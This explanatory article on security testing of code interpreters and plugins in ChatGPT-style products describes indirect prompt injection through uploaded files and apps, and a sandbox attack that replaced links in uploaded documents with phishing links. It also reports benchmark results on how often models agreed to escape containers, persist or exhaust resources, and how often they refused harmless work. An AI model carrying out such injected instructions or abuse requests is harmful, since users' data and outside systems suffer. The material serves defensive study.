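# Security evaluation of code interpreters and plugins in ChatGPT-style products

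## What a code interpreter and plugin environment consists of

A code interpreter is a tool that lets a language model write code and run it on the model provider's machines. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot can all do this. They can also read files that users upload and call services that other companies run. Such a product handles private data and runs newly written code, often together, so its security depends on how well it keeps its parts separate.

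The language model reads the conversation and writes code or requests. The code runs in a container, an isolated set of processes and files on a shared machine. Containers are a common form of sandbox, an environment meant to confine the code inside it. Network rules determine which outgoing traffic, called egress, the sandbox allows. Plugins and connected apps link the model to outside services, and a page in the user's browser displays the answer. Trust boundaries separate these parts, and data or commands should cross them only after a check.

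### One request from start to finish

Suppose a sales manager uploads a spreadsheet of last year's orders to ChatGPT and asks it to find the ten customers who cut their spending most and compare the list with account notes in a connected Google Drive.

The file goes from the manager's browser to OpenAI's servers and then into a container. *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, Park's report for the security company Trend Micro, reconstructs this part of the route, partly by inspecting the container from inside and partly by deduction. ChatGPT started a Linux container whenever a conversation needed one. A small web server inside it took in uploaded files, received code from ChatGPT's own servers and sent back results. The user controls one side of this first boundary and OpenAI the other, but the manager may not have written the spreadsheet, which could have come from a supplier. In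 June 2024 Park uploaded an Excel file containing a hyperlink. The software in the container failed while parsing it, causing an error that the web server did not handle properly. A fix arrived in December. Park argues that attackers could build on failures like this to leak data, though the test produced only a crash and a vague error message.

Next, according to the University of Maine System's user guide *ChatGPT*, the model reads the first several rows of the file to find column names and data types, then writes Python to answer the question. The contents of the cells are now in the same stream of text as the manager's request. At this boundary, whoever wrote the spreadsheet controls the file and the provider, which trained the model, controls the model, but no mechanism separates data from instructions. Prompt injection exploits this lack of separation with text that makes a model follow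 an attacker's instructions. The injection is indirect when the text comes from a file, a web page or a tool's result rather than from the user.

According to OpenAI's *Data analysis with ChatGPT*, the container then runs the code in a stateful Jupyter notebook, where variables and files from one step remain available to the next, and the environment cannot make external web requests. A boundary separates the container from the host machine, which may also be running other customers' containers. Network rules separate the container from the internet, with a few exceptions for things like software packages that have varied over time. OpenAI and any cloud company whose machines it rents control both sides of the host boundary, but the code inside the container reflects what the user asked for and, if an injection has succeeded, what an attacker asked for.

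When the code finishes, its output goes back to OpenAI's servers and into the model's context. This output can be unsafe because it comes from a machine that has just run code nobody reviewed, which is presumably why Park recommends validating data in both directions. The output also gives injected text another way to reach the model. Hostile text in row 4,000 would not appear in a preview of the first several rows, but it would still reach the model if the program printed that row.

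To read the notes in Google Drive, the model has to call an outside service. *LLM Platform Security* (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2023) describes how this kind of call works for the plugins of that year. The platform first gives the model a plain-language description of the service and the requests it accepts. The model matches the user's prompt against the description, picks a request and fills in the parameters. The service processes the request on its own server and returns a response, which the model interprets and formats for the user. The platform mediates all of this except for a few direct interactions between the user and the service, such as logging in.

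Connected apps, the current version of plugins, work inside an outside account that the user has authorised. OpenAI controls ChatGPT's side of the connection, and the other company controls its own side under its own terms of service. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* lists relevant context from conversations, stored memories if that feature is on, and the user's approximate location among the things an app may receive. The user can choose how often ChatGPT asks for approval, from "Always ask" to, for some apps, "Allow all actions". This setting doesn't change what the app can reach, which depends on the access the user granted when connecting it. If a manager connects a whole Drive, all of it is exposed, however often ChatGPT asks for approval. The text the app returns may also have been written by someone other than the user.

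Last, the answer appears in the browser. It may include a plain table or an interactive chart, and since October 2026 ChatGPT has been able to build small tools such as calculators into a reply. OpenAI's *Introducing apps in ChatGPT* also invites outside developers to define an app's interface with their own code. The provider controls the page, which displays content from the model, the file and the app. The user controls the browser and is logged in there to ChatGPT and probably to many other services. The browser also has the ordinary internet connection that the container lacks. If an attacker can get the page to contact an outside address with private data attached, the attacker can exfiltrate that data, meaning send it to someone who should not have it. The container's network rules do not prevent this.

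### Who might attack, and whom

Security analysts use threat modelling to identify possible attacks in advance. They list what each participant in a system can do, consider how a hostile participant could abuse it, and group the attacks by the attacker's goal. Iqbal and colleagues did this for ChatGPT's plugins with three participants: the user, the platform and the plugin. They assumed no trust between any two of them and treated each as both a potential attacker and a potential victim. An outsider could also compromise any of the three and gain its capabilities.

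A security evaluation of a product with a code interpreter has to consider more parties. Files and web pages are written by people who never signed up for the product, different customers' containers may share hardware, and the model itself writes programs.

| Possible attacker | What the attacker controls | Who could suffer |
|---|---|---|
| The user | Prompts, uploads and, through them, the code in the container | The provider, other users, outsiders |
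| The author of a file, web page or message | Text that the model reads | The user, and anyone who receives the user's results |
| The maker of a plugin or custom GPT | Descriptions, instructions, responses, sometimes interface code | The user, the provider, makers of other plugins |
| Another customer | A separate container, possibly on the same machine | Other users, the provider |
| The model | The code and requests that it generates | Anyone within reach of its tools |

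A custom GPT, in the third row, is a version of ChatGPT that a third party has set up with its own instructions, reference files and connections to outside services. Its maker has unusually direct influence over the model, because the model receives the maker's instructions before the user types anything.

The entry for the model does not depend on any theory about the model's intentions. A program that deletes the wrong column does damage even without an attacker, and OpenAI tells users to review generated code and its assumptions before relying on a result. Iqbal and colleagues similarly point out that the plugin risks they found might come from bugs, poor practice or badly defined interfaces as easily as from malice. The cause matters little to the person whose data leaks, but it matters more to a tester, because a defence against deliberate deception will not catch a careless developer's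 mistakes.

OpenAI now lets eligible users set up tasks that start when a new Gmail message arrives, when someone posts in a Slack channel, or when there is activity on a GitHub pull request. A stranger can therefore start a run of the agent by sending an email when the user is not watching. The task is limited to the permissions the app already has, and it pauses if an action needs approval, so security depends heavily on which actions the user has approved in advance.

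### Why running code is not a breach

People pay for a code interpreter to run code of their choosing on a server, which would be about the worst flaw an ordinary website could have. The design therefore allows arbitrary code and focuses on containing it. When OpenAI released its version widely in July 2023, Datanami's *OpenAI Releases ChatGPT Code Interpreter, ‘Your Personal Data Analyst’* (2023) quoted the company's description of a Python interpreter in a "sandboxed, firewalled execution environment".

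Many alarming screenshots of code interpreters don't show a security flaw. Park obtained a list of the processes running in the container through a conversation with ChatGPT. The developer Simon Willison had it run "hello world" programs in Ruby, Go, Swift and several other languages, and published the results in *ChatGPT Containers can now run bash, pip/npm install packages, and download files* (2026). Neither had breached anything, because each was looking at a temporary machine set aside for their own session. It would be a security problem if the code had read another customer's files, reached the host, or opened a connection that the network rules forbid.

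It also matters whose instructions the code carries out. If the manager asks ChatGPT to list every file in the container, the listing is a legitimate service, but if an instruction hidden in the supplier's spreadsheet produces the same listing, an outsider has given orders in the manager's session. The code and the container could be identical in both cases, so inspecting the container alone would not tell them apart.

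An attacker can do harm without escaping the container, because the user's files are already inside it. Park showed that a background program in the sandbox could watch for documents the user uploaded and replace their links with links to phishing sites. The user then downloads an altered document from a tool they trust and may email it to colleagues. ChatGPT discards the container's state when the session ends, but sessions can last for hours, and by then the document has left the container. This attack is the best reason to take seriously Park's conclusion that isolation alone cannot make execution secure. It is stronger evidence than the parsing error of June 2024, because the harm is visible and follows from normal functions. Park therefore recommends, among other defences, limits on background processes and checks on whether files have changed.

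Stealing data requires three conditions, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send information out. If any one is missing, the theft fails. In *Claude Code for web*, a post about Anthropic's online coding agent, Willison argues that the way to remove the third is to cut off the network. The manager's request involves the first two by design, because the model is meant to read company data and other people's documents together. The container has no open route to the internet, so the remaining ways out are the connected app and the browser page.

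### From Code Interpreter to ChatGPT Work

The names of these features have changed often enough to cause confusion about what a given test covered. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* list three kinds of experimental plugins on 23 March 2023: a browsing tool, Code Interpreter, and third-party plugins. OpenAI began releasing Code Interpreter to all subscribers to the paid Plus plan that July, and by late August was calling it Advanced Data Analysis. Custom GPTs followed in November 2023. Actions replaced third-party plugins, and Iqbal and colleagues describe them as similar in structure but contained in a custom GPT.

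In June 2025 OpenAI added connectors that linked ChatGPT to outside accounts, and it then released ChatGPT agent, which had its own computer. VentureBeat's *OpenAI unveils ChatGPT agent that gives ChatGPT its own computer* reported that the agent's protections included a confirmation prompt before it sent an email and a "Watch Mode" that paused work when the user became inactive. Other companies were building similar tools. In September 2025 Anthropic gave Claude a code interpreter built around Bash, the standard Linux command language. In December 2025 OpenAI renamed its connectors "apps" and opened a directory of them.

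The container also changed, with less notice, so a security test of this environment can go out of date without any announcement. In January 2026 Willison found by experiment that ChatGPT's container could run Bash commands directly and install extra software packages. He could find no documentation of either. By the end of August, ordinary chats seemed to have lost the ability to install packages, according to *Simon Willison's hands-on test of ChatGPT Work* (2026), The AI Wire's summary of a later Willison post.

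The largest change came on 9 July 2026 with ChatGPT Work, an agent for long tasks that operates across a user's files and apps. *Unpacking ChatGPT Work* (Shlok, 2026) reconstructs its design from the outside. Work runs in a microVM, a small virtual machine, which has 8 processors and 20 gigabytes of memory for Pro subscribers. The default container in OpenAI's service for developers, by contrast, has one gigabyte of memory and expires after twenty minutes idle, according to Real Python's *OpenAI Code Interpreter*. Work's files persist between sessions. Its web browser runs as a separate service, so the agent can use a site where the user is logged in without access to the password.

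The bigger security difference is network access. Ordinary chats still use a container that blocks outbound connections, whereas Work's environment has internet access that appears open to every domain by default, according to The AI Wire's report of Willison's findings. That puts all three parts of the trifecta in one place, and Willison had found no explanation from OpenAI of how Work resists prompt injection. The walkthrough above therefore describes Chat. In Work, the container handling the manager's spreadsheet could send data out directly. This difference may not last long, as Shlok reports that OpenAI intends to merge the two modes by the end of 2026.

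The term "plugin" has returned with a new meaning. In 2023 it meant a third-party service that the model could call. Since July 2026, when a Plugin Directory replaced the directory of apps, it has meant a package. OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* lists the possible contents as skills (written instructions for a workflow), connected apps, templates that help administrators set up apps, and extensions that add interactive views. Some plugins contain only skills and contact no outside service. A connected app is now the closest equivalent to a 2023 plugin, and it still needs its own authorisation after the user installs the plugin that contains it.

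OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. According to its *Managing GPT access in Enterprise and Edu workspaces*, affected business customers lost the ability to create new ones on 26 October 2026. The standard retirement date is 11 December, but some government and other workspaces continue until February 2027. Creators can move their instructions and reference files into plugins.

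## Who tests these products, and what counts as a vulnerability

How much a security test can prove depends on what the tester can see. An engineer at OpenAI can read ChatGPT's source code and logs, while an independent researcher can usually use only the web interface available to any customer. Park and Willison both explored ChatGPT's container through that interface.

| Source of evidence | Tester's access | What it can show | What it cannot show |
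|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's internal testing | Source code, logs, host machines | Why a boundary failed and whom the failure affected | Anything the provider does not publish |
| Bug bounties (payment for reported flaws) | Ordinary accounts on the live product | That a particular attack works | The cause, or how many other attacks failed |
| Security firms' research | Usually ordinary accounts, sometimes more under contract | How small flaws combine into a serious attack | How typical those flaws are |
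| Academic surveys of plugins | Published descriptions and ordinary use of many plugins | How common a risky practice is | What a plugin's maker does with data on its own server |
| Benchmarks | A model reached through a programming interface, or a copy of the product | How often an attack works under fixed conditions | Whether the live product would behave the same way |

### What testers can see

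Internal testers have the best access, but outsiders learn little from their work. OpenAI's *Defense Factory* describes a sprint in which more than 250 people used the company's latest security models to find, confirm and fix flaws across its systems. A chart shows how many urgent and high-priority findings staff marked as finished over five weeks. OpenAI cautions beside the chart that marking a finding as finished does not prove that a fix was deployed and independently verified. Because the count covers the whole company, readers also can't use it to judge the code interpreter in particular. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would join its next sprint. Those researchers may get something closer to an insider's view, but the public will see only what the two companies release.

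Security firms that attack the live product on their own initiative start with less, but their successes are hard to dispute. In *Hacking OpenAI*, rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob (2026), from the firm Hacktron, describe how they took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts that July. They combined a flaw in image-handling software on OpenAI's community forum with a weakness in the company's login system. To prove their access without having to read anything confidential, they used one employee's coding agent to propose a change to OpenAI's internal code. The attack did not involve the code interpreter, so a test confined to the interpreter would have missed it. By November OpenAI had enlisted Hacktron to test its connections to outside services, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

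Bounty hunters are more numerous and more mixed in skill. The Record's *ChatGPT's maker has over 4,500 hackers looking for bugs* quotes Casey Ellis, the founder of Bugcrowd, which runs OpenAI's programme, calling the initial response "noisy". It drew many people who would not normally enter such a competition. Hunters may use only their own accounts, and if they come across someone else's data they must stop, report it and delete their copies. They can therefore open two accounts and check whether one can access the other, but they cannot investigate the extent of a real leak.

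In *URGENT*, Uzonyi (2026) describes receiving what looked like a stranger's medical information during ordinary use of ChatGPT. A reviewer closed the report as not reproducible. OpenAI later reopened it and rated it critical, after a wider internal review had validated an underlying technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions". According to Uzonyi's abstract, OpenAI confirmed that the data belonged to another user. According to the case history, however, OpenAI did not confirm that the content was authentic or that it contained anyone's personal information.

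Uzonyi argues that outsiders cannot settle such a question, because language models also invent detailed, plausible records. A false alarm from 2025 supports this. A researcher reported that an OpenAI transcription model was returning other people's conversations, including a financial report on an obscure company in Kazakhstan. OpenAI explained that a bug had cut overlong audio down to an empty query, and the model had then made up a reply. The researcher accepted the explanation and apologised. Only someone with access to the provider's records could have distinguished the invented text from a real leak, so Uzonyi seems right to recommend that reviewers check those records before closing such a report.

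Academic surveys cover many products but examine each in less depth. Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner could compare many plugins in their 2023 study because they could read the descriptions that plugin makers wrote for the model. They could not inspect the servers behind the plugins, so researchers doing such a survey can find a plugin that asks for more data than it needs but cannot tell what happens to the data afterwards.

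Benchmarks come closest to ordinary measurement. Researchers run a fixed set of attacks and report the attack success rate, the share that achieve their harmful effect, or the refusal rate, the share of harmful requests that the model declines. Unlike bounty reports, these scores also count failed attacks. However, a model tested through an API may lack the consumer product's filters, approval prompts and network rules, and may run code in a different container. A benchmark score therefore applies to the set-up tested, and someone still has to check whether it holds for the product.

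### What OpenAI pays for

OpenAI's bug bounty rules on Bugcrowd exclude running code inside the Python sandbox, because "This is an intended product feature." Anyone who believes they have run code outside the sandbox must include output that identifies the operating system. To help testers tell the difference, OpenAI says that inside the sandbox they would see a single user called "sandbox" and a version of the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) dated 2016.

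The wording was in place by November 2024, when Willison quoted it in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* and judged it "significantly more useful than their official documentation". *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports changes to payments in the programme's latest revision but does not mention the sandbox rule. The exclusion probably still stands, since the reason for it has not changed. The description of the sandbox is more likely to be out of date. ChatGPT's container has since become able to run Bash directly, and Work runs in a different kind of machine, so a tester who relied on the old description could mistake an ordinary session for an escape.

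OpenAI also excludes the content of prompts and responses unless it has a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of a service. This rules out jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and persuading the model to write malicious code. Prompt injection fitted badly into this scheme because the model's mistake looks like a content problem but can cause a security problem, such as the theft of a user's email.

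OpenAI (2026) addressed the gap in March with a separate Safety Bug Bounty. It accepts attacks in which a third party's text takes over a user's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, provided the behaviour can be reproduced at least half the time. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports that the programme covers connected apps (formerly called connectors) and pays up to $7,500. Pogorelec gives a base payment of up to $100,000 for an exceptional critical finding in the conventional programme. OpenAI may move a report from one programme to the other, but the difference in pay still gives skilled researchers a reason to look for conventional flaws first.

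The 50% threshold helps reviewers reproduce results, since models respond differently to the same input, but it is a poor guide to risk. An injection that works one time in five would fall below the threshold, yet an attacker who sent it to five people would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. The attacker could raise those odds by emailing a thousand people, which costs little more than emailing five.

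A flaw can also fall outside a bounty's scope and still put people at risk. Zero Day Initiative's *(0Day) OpenAI Codex Sandbox Escape Vulnerability* (2026) describes a dispute over such a flaw in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The flaw was in the software that users install themselves, not the container behind ChatGPT. A malicious code repository could get past the sandbox and run code with the user's permissions. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour in April 2026 and a week later rejected the report as out of scope for the bounty. Zero Day Initiative, a programme that passes researchers' findings to software makers, replied that it took no bounties and asked when the flaw would be fixed. OpenAI answered that the flaw was not in the default version of the product. If so, fewer people were exposed, but anyone using the affected configuration was still at risk. Zero Day Initiative published its warning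 without a fix.

### The argument over exploring the sandbox

OpenAI's exclusion of sandboxed code has repeatedly disappointed people who thought they had broken in. In the forum thread *Hijacked the OpenAI Assistant Code Interpreter Successfully?*, a developer reported obtaining a list of the server's files and asked whether this was a security concern. Another user said they had simply asked for their list. Figueroa (2024), in *Prompt Injecting Your Way To Shell*, ran scripts, moved files and looked through a folder marked as internal, then went to Bugcrowd hoping for a reward of up to $20,000 and found the exclusion. Despite the title, this was not the kind of prompt injection that harms a victim, because Figueroa was the user.

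The most detailed complaint came in 2023 from a user who had spent about twenty hours with the original Code Interpreter. GPT-4 would list rules it supposedly followed, such as reading files only in one folder and never running system commands. The user got it to break six of them and took this as a sign of neglected security.

An OpenAI engineer who had worked on the feature replied that the user had misunderstood where the boundaries were. Neither the model nor the Python interpreter was supposed to provide any security. Nothing in the container was private, including the code that ran the service, and the engineer said a customer renting a cloud server would expect to see similar things. Some of the "rules" were meant to stop the model from making a mess of the machine, and others were unwanted habits that OpenAI was trying to remove. Measures such as cutting off internet access protected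 other people.

The engineer was right on the main point. A model's description of its own limits is weak evidence that they exist, and a security boundary that depended on the model's refusals would fail whenever someone found a better phrasing. It is safer to assume that the user controls everything in the container and to enforce the boundary around it. File listings, shell access and readable system files are therefore not valid complaints unless they expose something that belongs to someone else. But the forum's answer to the developer, that no damage was possible because it was a sandbox, goes too far, since Park's altered documents did their damage without leaving the container.

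Three complaints have more merit. The first is that files persisted between conversations. The 2023 user saved a file in one chat and found it in another, contrary to GPT-4's earlier statement that sessions were separate. The engineer explained that each user had one sandbox, agreed that the overlap was surprising, and said it had no security impact. That is true as long as only the user gives the model instructions. If malicious instructions in a document had taken control of one conversation, they might have reached files that the user had uploaded in another. Nobody in the exchange demonstrated such an attack, but an evaluation should test for it, especially now that Work keeps files between sessions.

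Figueroa also found that someone who received a shared conversation could use a different account to open a file in the conversation's container. The engineer's argument does not apply here, because the file has passed from one user to another. This may still be harmless, since the owner chose to share the conversation. Figueroa shows one successful case and does not establish whether the recipient could open files that the conversation never mentioned. Many users presumably don't expect to share the files, and that is a good enough reason to test this behavior and warn them about it.

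The last of the three affects the makers of custom GPTs. Figueroa extracted the instructions and reference files behind one of them and at first thought this was a bug, but then concluded that OpenAI allowed it for the sake of transparency. The bounty rules are weak evidence of that motive, because OpenAI could refuse to pay for reports of something without wanting it to happen. The motive would make no difference to a company that had uploaded an internal price list. The container worked as intended in this case, and the complaint is that makers may not know their files are readable.

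### Why the public record is lopsided

Readers mostly hear about flaws that have been reported and fixed. OpenAI's bounty rules require researchers to keep the details confidential until the company authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving a report. Uzonyi's July 2026 paper still carries a notice that OpenAI had approved only one statement, that the author had submitted a report and received an award.

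The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities is a better guide to flaws in OpenAI's downloadable tools than to flaws in its code interpreter. Each entry has a CVE number, which lets everyone refer to the same flaw. OpenAI assigns these numbers for its own products, and its policy (OpenAI, 2025) is generally to give them to flaws in software it distributes and not to flaws on its servers. The policy also excludes jailbreaks, misconfigurations and anything the company's standard internal processes discover. ChatGPT's code interpreter runs in a container on OpenAI's servers, so the company could find and repair a serious weakness there without adding to the catalogue.

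Tests that find no flaws are published even less often. A bounty hunter who spends a month failing to escape the container earns nothing, and a security firm has little reason to write about a failed attempt. Without the number of failed attempts, nobody can calculate how often attacks succeed. A lack of published escapes could mean that the container is secure, that few capable people have attacked it, or that those who escaped have kept quiet. Bonuses also influence what researchers test. Pogorelec reports that OpenAI will set aside bonuses for testing newly launched features, which makes sense for the company but gives researchers less reason to return to older ones.

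Many of the people who publish this research also sell security products or services. Figueroa's article contains advertisements for 0DIN's scanning products, and Hacktron's has a button to book a demonstration. This does not make their findings false. *Do the Math* (Goyal, 2026), another security firm's account of an attack on live ChatGPT, reports that OpenAI fixed the flaw and rated it high severity, which OpenAI could easily contradict if it were false. The commercial motive is more visible in the framing, as when an article has a headline about a break-in but explains several pages later that everything worked as designed. OpenAI has a similar interest, because its account of hardening its own systems also demonstrates what its security models can do.

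## Whether the model refuses to run harmful code

A model's refusal rate is one of the easier security figures to measure from outside. It is harder to interpret, because the container should stay secure even if the model never refuses.

### What a refusal adds to the container

The OpenAI engineer who defended the original Code Interpreter in 2023 said that OpenAI did not rely on the model for any security. In *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues (2024) at Meta argued that a product with a code interpreter needs a hardened sandbox first, and then a model trained to decline malicious requests as an additional layer. They conceded that no training can guarantee that a model will never write malicious code. The two positions are compatible, since the engineer was explaining what OpenAI's security boundary depended on and the Meta researchers were recommending an addition to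 such a boundary.

In *CYBERSECEVAL 3*, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024) describe two practical benefits of refusals. They slow attackers, who have to keep finding new wording, and they signal to the provider's security staff that an attack may be under way. Neither benefit requires the model to refuse every time. The signal is probably noisy, though, because curious customers and bounty hunters also trigger refusals when they probe the sandbox, and a well-disguised attack triggers none.

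A model's refusal matters most for attacks that the container does not prevent. Bhatt and colleagues give the examples of social engineering, which means deceiving people into doing something harmful, and "reflected" attacks, which use the sandbox as a base for attacking other systems. Neither requires escaping the sandbox. A program written to attack another company's server would fail in an ordinary ChatGPT conversation because the container has no open route to the internet. ChatGPT Work appears to have one, so the same program could reach its target there unless the model refused to run it or another filter blocked it.

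### The CyberSecEval tests of 2024

Bhatt and colleagues wrote 500 prompts asking a model to abuse its code interpreter, 100 in each of five categories: social engineering, reflected attacks, escaping the container, gaining higher privileges, and keeping a malicious program running after the user logs out or the machine restarts. They sent the prompts to models from the Llama, CodeLlama and GPT families and used a second model to judge whether each answer complied with the request.

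On average the models complied with 35% of the requests, and individual models ranged from 13% to 47%. (The paper's conclusion attaches that range to prompt injection, apparently by mistake, since the introduction gives 26% to 41% for those tests.)

Bhatt and colleagues did not run the code, which avoided the danger of executing live attacks, kept the test cheap, and let other people use it without setting up an interpreter. The 35% therefore measures willingness and gives little evidence of danger. A program that claimed to escape a container but did nothing could still count as compliance. So could one that sends phishing emails, even though it would fail in a container with no network access. Some of the prompts were also muddled. One asked for a program that breaks out of a sandbox but required that it contain nothing harmful.

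The same paper introduced the false refusal rate, which is the share of harmless requests that a model declines because it mistakes them for dangerous ones. Without this measure, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score despite being useless. One version of CodeLlama refused 70% of a set of harmless but suspicious-sounding security questions, while several other models stayed below 15%. However, Bhatt and colleagues applied the measure only to requests for help with cyberattacks in general, so their results don't show whether the models that refused most of the interpreter prompts would also have refused ordinary work in the interpreter.

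When Wan and colleagues reused the interpreter prompts in July 2024, compliance rates were far lower. Llama 3 405B, then Meta's largest model, complied with 1% of the prompts, and GPT-4 Turbo with 0.8%. Each model answered 500 prompts once, so these rates amount to five failures for Llama and four for GPT-4 Turbo, yet the paper describes the Llama models as more susceptible than their peers. The comparison was also uneven, as Wan and colleagues acknowledge, because GPT-4 Turbo came with OpenAI's guardrails and Llama was tested without any.

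Adding Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests and answers, reduced compliance to zero, but the test conditions favored the filter. Meta had added a category for interpreter abuse to Llama Guard, trained it on examples, and then tested it on Meta's own prompts. Each test was a single message, with no jailbreak or second attempt. Wan and colleagues warn that real attackers would probably still get past both the filter and the model, and they describe secure sandboxing and usage monitoring as key.

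The two papers tested mostly different models, so the fall from 35% to about 1% does not measure improvement in any one model. Safety training may account for much of the fall. The prompts had also been public since April, which makes a low score on them harder to trust. The leading models of mid-2024 differed by one prompt on this test, so it is of little use for judging the models of late 2026.

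### CIRCLE

The next benchmark, from *Running in CIRCLE?* (Chua, 2025), did run the code. It tested whether models would carry out jobs that use up a machine's processor time, memory or disk space. This is called resource exhaustion, and an attacker can use it to slow or stop a service for everyone else. Chua, who works at Singapore's Government Technology Agency, chose this threat partly because an attacker can start a heavy job with one message, without knowing about any software flaws.

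The benchmark has 1,260 prompts. Sixty are "direct" prompts that simply describe a demanding task, with 20 tasks for each of the three resources. The other 1,200 are "indirect" prompts, which present 60 further tasks with 20 different cover stories each, such as a claim that the user is tuning a system that adds servers automatically. OpenAI's o3-pro helped draft the prompts, and Chua reviewed them by hand.

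Chua sent every prompt to seven models from OpenAI and Google with the provider's own code interpreter switched on. GPT-4.1 then read the reply, the code and its output, and assigned one of six outcomes: the model refused, suggested a safer version, asked a question, wrote code that did not do the job, completed the task, or ran out of time. GPT-4.1 was also one of the seven models tested, so it graded its own replies as well as those of the other models.

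| Model | Refused | Completed | Timed out | Wrong code | Asked a question | Suggested safer version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 7.1% | 70.2% | 12.2% | 8.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.5% | 43.7% | 17.0% | 18.7% | 18.5% | 1.7% |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 1.0% | 40.5% | 20.9% | 10.8% | 26.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 1.6% | 38.2% | 14.8% | 6.3% | 37.1% | 2.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview | 4.0% | 20.3% | 53.0% | 9.2% | 10.5% | 2.9% |
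| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 4.8% | 19.8% | 65.1% | 8.3% | 1.0% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 1.6% | 16.4% | 28.3% | 37.9% | 14.7% | 1.1% |

None of the models refused often. o4-mini refused the most, at 7.1% of prompts, yet it also completed 70.2% of them, more than any other model. Chua finds this paradoxical and describes the model as severely susceptible once execution begins. A simpler explanation is that o4-mini almost never asked a question and seldom wrote code that didn't do what the prompt required, so when it did not refuse, it usually completed the task. Gemini 2.0 Flash appears safer by completion rate partly because more than a third of its answers were wrong. Because the benchmark counts competent programming as a vulnerability, it tends to penalise models that program better.

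### Whether a finished job is a security failure

Chua kept the prompts within the limits typical of hosted interpreters, such as one or two gigabytes of memory and no network connection, and told the providers about them before publishing. This was a responsible way to test live services, but it also means that the completed tasks were designed to be ones the interpreter could handle. In a transcript that Chua reproduces, the model calculates the largest array that will fit under a limit of about two gigabytes and settles on 1.9, roughly as a careful engineer would.

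A customer who ties up a temporary container for two minutes mostly inconveniences themselves. The job would be a security failure if it slowed down other customers' containers, got around the provider's limits, or made someone else pay for it. CIRCLE did not measure the effect on other customers, and the provider is best placed to observe it.

The cost of abuse is a more realistic worry for developers who build on these interpreters. If a shop adds an interpreter to its customer-service chatbot, strangers could run one heavy job after another at the shop's expense. OpenAI was charging about three cents a session when Chua ran the tests, so a thousand sessions would cost about $30 before any charge for the model itself. Chua rightly notes that developers often cannot see how much of the provider's computing resources their users are consuming, which makes this abuse hard to spot.

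The timeouts are even harder to read as failures. Chua gives the limit as five minutes when describing how the prompts ran and as three minutes when defining the outcome. Google documented its own limit of 30 seconds, which Chua acknowledges influenced the Gemini results. One of the published direct prompts asks for a calculation lasting between 90 and 150 seconds. Google's interpreter would cut that off, as such a limit is meant to do, while an interpreter with a five-minute limit would let the same code finish. Gemini 2.5 Pro's 65.1% therefore reflects Google's time limit much more than the model's behavior.

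### Whether disguise made a difference

One of Chua's main conclusions is that disguised prompts substantially weaken the models' defences. As evidence, Chua reports that models completed 25.0% of direct prompts and 16.0% of disguised ones, while timeouts rose from 6.7% to 29.3%. These figures cannot be averages for the whole benchmark. The mean completion rate across the seven models was about 36%, and disguised prompts made up 95% of the set, so the mean for disguised prompts must also be close to 36%. The figures match the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash alone.

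For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the judge classed the remaining 68.3% of direct prompts as wrong code. Completed tasks, timeouts and wrong code add up to 100%, so the model refused none of the direct prompts, and disguising them could hardly have made it refuse less often. The rise in timeouts may have a simple cause, since code that skips the demanding part of a task is less likely to run for long.

o4-mini moved in the opposite direction. It completed 70.7% of the disguised prompts and, working back from the totals, about 60% of the direct ones. But the direct and disguised prompts contain different tasks, so even a consistent gap would not show what the cover stories did. To find out, a tester would have to send each task both with a cover story and without one.

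Chua also cites a chi-square test as evidence that the type of prompt strongly influences the outcome, but the test does not isolate the effect of disguising a prompt. A chi-square test checks whether groups differ in how their results are distributed. Its effect size, Cramér's V, is given by V² = χ² / (N × k), where N is the number of results and k is one less than the number of groups or the number of outcomes, whichever is smaller. Chua reports χ² = 3,803 and V = 0.2937. Seven models and 1,260 prompts give N = 8,820, so k is 5. That requires at least six groups, and a comparison of direct with disguised prompts has only two. The test must have separated the results by model, perhaps splitting each model by prompt type as well, and it shows that those groups differed.

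The published margins of error are probably also too narrow. They are the size you would expect from 1,200 unrelated prompts, but the disguised set consists of 60 tasks, each repeated with 20 different cover stories.

The low refusal rate still stands despite all this. In 2025 these seven models would nearly always attempt a heavy computing job, or at least discuss it, so a provider could not rely on them to prevent resource exhaustion. Nor should it want to, since scientists and analysts run heavy jobs for good reasons and a model can't reliably tell them apart from attackers. A cap on time and memory doesn't require that distinction because it applies to every user. *CIBER* (2026), a later benchmark for code interpreter agents, also criticises CIRCLE, but for covering only resource exhaustion and relying on costly scoring by a model.

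### Refusals in the models of 2026

*Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) reviews thirteen collections of malicious-code prompts from 2023 to 2025. Some of the most detailed figures for current models come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards. Anthropic tested them in Claude Code, its coding agent, with 61 malicious requests, including requests for malware and covert monitoring software, and 61 legitimate ones that might sound suspicious, such as checking a website for weaknesses. It ran each request ten times. In a separate test, it gave the models 112 harmful tasks to perform by operating a computer.

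| Model | Refused malicious requests (Claude Code) | Helped with legitimate requests (Claude Code) | Refused harmful computer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% | 84.7% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% | 85.7% |

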